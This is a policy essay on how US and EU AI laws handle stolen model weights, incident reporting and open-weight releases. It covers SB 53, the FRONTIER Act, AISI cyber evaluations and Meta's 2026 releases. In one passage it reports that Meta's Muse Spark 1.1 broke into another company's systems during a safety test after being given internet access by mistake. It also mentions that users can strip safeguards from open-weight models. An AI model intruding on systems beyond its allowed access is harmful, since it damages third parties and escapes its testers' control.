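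According to the findings in California's SB 53, timely reports are essential to "ensure that public authorities are promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". A stolen frontier model is such a risk even before anyone is hurt.

The objection that reporting is a burden is weak for a short notice and stronger for a detailed investigation. Staff trying to stop a theft should not have to spend their first three days writing a report for regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where a full report would interfere with the response, the company could send a simple notice and provide details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would also require only a brief report for a wide range of events and extensive disclosure for a narrower range. The FRONTIER Act currently sets the same 72-hour deadline whether a curious employee opened a restricted file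 or a spy copied the whole model, and it could adopt a similar division.

A reporting duty can also reward poor monitoring, because a company that monitors poorly may discover fewer thefts, and so have fewer to report, than one that checks its logs carefully. The cybersecurity provisions should reduce this problem because they require large developers to explain how they identify incidents. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to look for them.

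Companies could also have to report the same theft to several governments. California's law partly addresses this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's incident reporting requirements. A company that follows the designated rule also satisfies the state's requirements. This could help if Congress passed a version of the FRONTIER Act that left state laws in place.

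Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A report filed soon after a theft may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and a leak could help the next thief. Sharing the report with more people makes it more useful but also creates more places from which it could leak. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but its officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The FRONTIER Act would restrict reports to federal staff who need them, but would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive them.

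California's annual summary and the similar report that the FRONTIER Act would require from 2028 would be anonymous, but they would cover so few developers that readers might still guess which one had lost its weights. Officials can leave out details that would compromise a company's security, but they would have to judge how much an expert could infer from the rest.

Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but warn against confining useful information to a state agency that cannot act on it. They want reports to reach capable federal officials and, where appropriate, close allies. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. If weights are stolen, a company could provide most of the benefit of such sharing by giving short, early notice of which model was taken, when, and what it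 could help the thief do, without describing its defences in detail.

The duty to send that notice does not require a company to keep its weights secret. It applies after the company's protections have failed. A developer with weak security would comply with the reporting rule if it reported a theft on time, although it might have broken a separate promise about cybersecurity. The developer could also publish the same weights without violating the reporting rule.

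## Whether the laws discourage developers from publishing weights

The enacted state laws give developers little reason to keep weights private. California's SB 53, the only one in force, requires paperwork for a release but does not hold developers responsible for what others later do with the weights. Some federal proposals could discourage publication much more. Meta published one large model and withheld a stronger one in October 2026, and it did not mention a safety law when it publicly explained these decisions.

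### How a law can keep weights private without saying so

A developer may withhold weights because it fears having to pay for harm that others cause with copies. A law creates this fear if it makes developers liable for harm their models cause, or if it bans releases that pose an unreasonable risk and counts misuse of altered copies as part of that risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's bill of June 2025 contained such bans, and the SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, contains a liability rule. These rules affect open-weight developers most, because they cannot intervene after release and often earn nothing from the copies that expose them to claims. The California, New York and Illinois laws contain no such ban or liability rule, though ordinary negligence claims remain possible.

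Other duties assume that the developer still controls the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that once the weights are public, developers cannot apply monitoring, request filters and user bans to every copy. A law that required these safeguards for every copy would therefore rule out open release.

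Shutdown duties are the clearest example. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has not passed, would require companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system", as the Center for AI Safety quotes it. Its effect on publication depends on whether "system" includes downloaded copies. California's legislators settled the same question for their own bill, SB 1047, by adding a few words.

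Requiring repeated tests is a milder deterrent to publishing weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a proposed Massachusetts law that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months. An open-weight developer could arrange these tests, but after a bad result it could only warn people who already had the model.

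Uncertainty about the law can deter a company from publishing weights even when the law allows it. If a company misjudges a vague rule, it can change or take down a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise waiting. Undefined standards have this effect, and so do rules that an agency will write only after the law passes, as under the SAFE draft. The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without defining it and gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power with a loosely worded trigger.

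How much uncertainty matters depends on the penalty for a mistake. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer. That is unlikely to change a decision to publish the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A $20 million daily fine under the AI Kill Switch Act might well change it.

### The supporters' case

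Supporters answer that these laws cover only the largest developers, treat open and closed models alike, and still allow developers to publish weights. The first point is largely right, since most people who adapt open-weight models have no duties under the state laws. But they would still suffer if large developers stopped publishing weights, as the AI Alliance warned in its campaign against New York's bill.

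Whether open and closed models should face the same rules is more contentious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would exempt less capable models entirely, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

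The same duties can still affect open-weight and closed developers differently. A test can be much harder for an open-weight model to pass, because its developer cannot restrict access if somebody removes the safeguards. Supporters of the laws can fairly reply that this reflects a real difference in risk.

Critics also question the motives behind the rules. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the biggest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain if customers have fewer free alternatives. That is a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but the risks could still be real.

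Simon Hedlin wants more American open-weight models but argues that they will probably need a different safety regime from hosted models, because users can modify the weights and developers cannot recall them (*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). Such a regime might require more testing before release and drop duties that depend on controlling the model afterwards. This seems more sensible than applying rules written for hosted models to every developer.

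Publishing weights remains lawful under the enacted laws, but the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would let officials refuse a release.

### A federal review that leaves open-weight models out

Some critics instead complain that the rules ask too little of open-weight developers. They point to the voluntary review of new models that the White House ordered in June 2026. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

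A company that takes part in this review can give the government a model up to 30 days before release, and the company's own staff then have limited access to the model. A developer that plans to publish its weights faces neither the wait nor the limit on access. As written, the review therefore gives companies a small reason to publish weights.

Some makers of open-weight models were displeased. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that some companies were unsure whether they could submit their models at all. Some people argued that customers might choose "government-approved" closed models instead. An exemption could therefore hurt open-weight developers commercially, although it imposes no duty on them. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, thought the burden fell on closed-model developers,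 writing that a closed-only framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University made the fullest argument for including open-weight models in the review. He opposes a general ban on them but argues that the decision to publish weights should not excuse a company from reducing a model's risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that broke into another company's systems during a safety test after a testing contractor mistakenly gave it internet access. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it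 would be odd if that plan exempted the newer model from the tests its predecessor needed.

One objection MacCarthy considers is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs. This only partly answers the objection, because the developer of a closed model can detect some of these attempts and respond. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them.

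The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on weights that are already online. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. A ban would probably keep a failed model away from ordinary businesses, but it would do less to stop a capable criminal group, which needs only one copy. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign developers and data centres, and wants an agreement with China.

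Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that Trump's voluntary review framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

### How far open-weight models lag in hacking ability

The exemption matters because open-weight models appear to be only months behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

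AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

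AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks, and they lacked the active defenders a real company might have. It also warned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models but trailed the leading US models "by a wide margin" on offensive cyber tasks. The model's safeguards did not block the attacks.

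A lag measured in months gives defenders some time to repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It also limits what an American secrecy rule could achieve, because the leading open-weight models in these tests were Chinese. If US law led American companies to withhold their weights, attackers could still download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

### What developers did in 2026

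Meta's releases are the most useful evidence, because the company published some weights and withheld others. It launched the first Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August it published Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion weights.

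On 15 October Meta published a much larger model with 816 billion weights, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said it wanted everyone to have access to the best models. It had given the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

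Three days earlier, Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, through its API. It did not say at launch whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), but it soon became clear that Meta wanted to keep them private. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Neither Wang's reported explanation nor Meta's announcement of the open model mentions a safety law.

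Nvidia and Mistral also published large models. Nvidia released the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, according to Tom's Hardware. Kitson reports that Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model intended to challenge Chinese companies' lead in open weights. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, whose security rules are stricter than those of the US state laws, but evidently still found it worthwhile to compete in open weights.

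These releases do not prove that the laws have no effect. The duties in California's SB 53 depend on whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Muse Spark Open may have taken fewer, and if so, its release shows little about whether the law deters developers. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights at a time. At six operations per active weight for each unit of text, training would reach the threshold after about 400 trillion units, an exceptionally large amount. This estimate is rough because Meta's announcement gives no figure for training compute, and later stages of training would add to the total.

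A company deterred by the law might publish a weaker model and withhold its most advanced one, much as Meta did. Commercial interest or concern about misuse would produce the same pattern, so the timing and the stated reasons are more informative than the releases alone. However, a company might prefer not to admit that legal advice had influenced it.

### Commercial motives and the companies' own caution

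Leading companies were cautious about open release before any of the state laws existed. In July 2025, two months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as its models approached superintelligence (Fortune (2025)). That month, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for more safety testing. Aidan Clark, the project's head of research, said, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model later (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

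Companies that sell access to models also have commercial reasons not to publish weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and had to show that they could make money. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more organisations run models themselves. Meta's move away from open weights in April followed an expensive reorganisation of its AI work, and *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI analysis, connected the move with the company's product ambitions.

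The law may even have given developers some incentives to publish weights. Kitson links Muse Spark Open to the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. The connection is doubtful, because the exemptions require a licence that permits free use, and Meta released the weights under a licence with "limited commercial terms". The exemptions also exclude models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, when Meta was still undecided about a different version of Muse Spark.

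SB 53 can still reinforce a company's own judgement about releasing weights, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Meta, for example, would break the law if it published a covered model that had failed its framework's release thresholds. It could loosen the thresholds, but until it did, its safety staff would have a legal argument against a risky release. This may be the most realistic way SB 53 keeps some weights private.

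The evidence suggests that commercial strategy and concern about misuse explained most decisions about publishing weights in 2026, and that the state laws had at most a small influence. It is a poor guide to how the stricter federal drafts would affect developers, since none of them has become law.

### What the open letter would change

The open letter on open-weight models of 24 July 2026 addressed a more immediate threat than the state laws. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which several of the companies that signed used, according to the Center for AI Safety. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 initial signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

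The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from unlawful copying of closed models. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

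If Congress followed this advice, it would presumably reject a general ban on open-weight models. The letter would do less to resolve the disputes over indirect effects, because it doesn't name a bill or propose rules on liability for altered copies, shutdown duties or pre-release testing. A legislator could agree with every request and still vote for the FRONTIER Act, because the word "premature" doesn't specify when a restriction would be justified. Signing the letter also didn't commit a company to publishing its best model, as Meta's decision about Muse Wonder soon showed.

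Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its optimism about security. He thought open access could help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine campaign took years. The letter contains little evidence against this concern about biology, since its main examples come from software, where defenders can often release a fix within days.

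### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbor

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a plan to increase the supply of American open-weight models. AI companies would receive a safe harbor, or conditional legal protection, from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. They could then work together on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

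The plan addresses commercial obstacles more than legal ones. According to the plan, leading companies withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation, and American open releases are too irregular for other businesses to plan around. Cooperation against distillation might ease the first problem, and a release schedule would solve the second for companies that accepted the bargain.

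Developers worried about safety laws would gain less from protection against antitrust claims, because it would not shield them from a lawsuit over harm done with a downloaded copy or excuse them from a shutdown duty. A safe harbor that addressed their concerns would have to limit liability for altered copies, perhaps on condition that the developer had passed the same evaluations. That limit would be harder to justify to victims, who might then be able to sue only an anonymous user.

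The plan would also introduce a form of clearance, since a participating company could not count a model towards its commitment until the model had passed an outside evaluation. This is much weaker than the MONITOR Act's approval rule because companies could choose not to participate, but those that did would have to keep a model's weights private until the model passed.

Hedlin proposes instead that the government pay developers directly for open-weight models that meet performance and safety criteria it sets in advance. He puts the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars. The payments would give companies a reason to bear the cost of careful testing, which they cannot easily recover from a model they give away. As with the Manhattan Institute's plan, much would depend on whether the safety criteria required testing the model with its safeguards removed.
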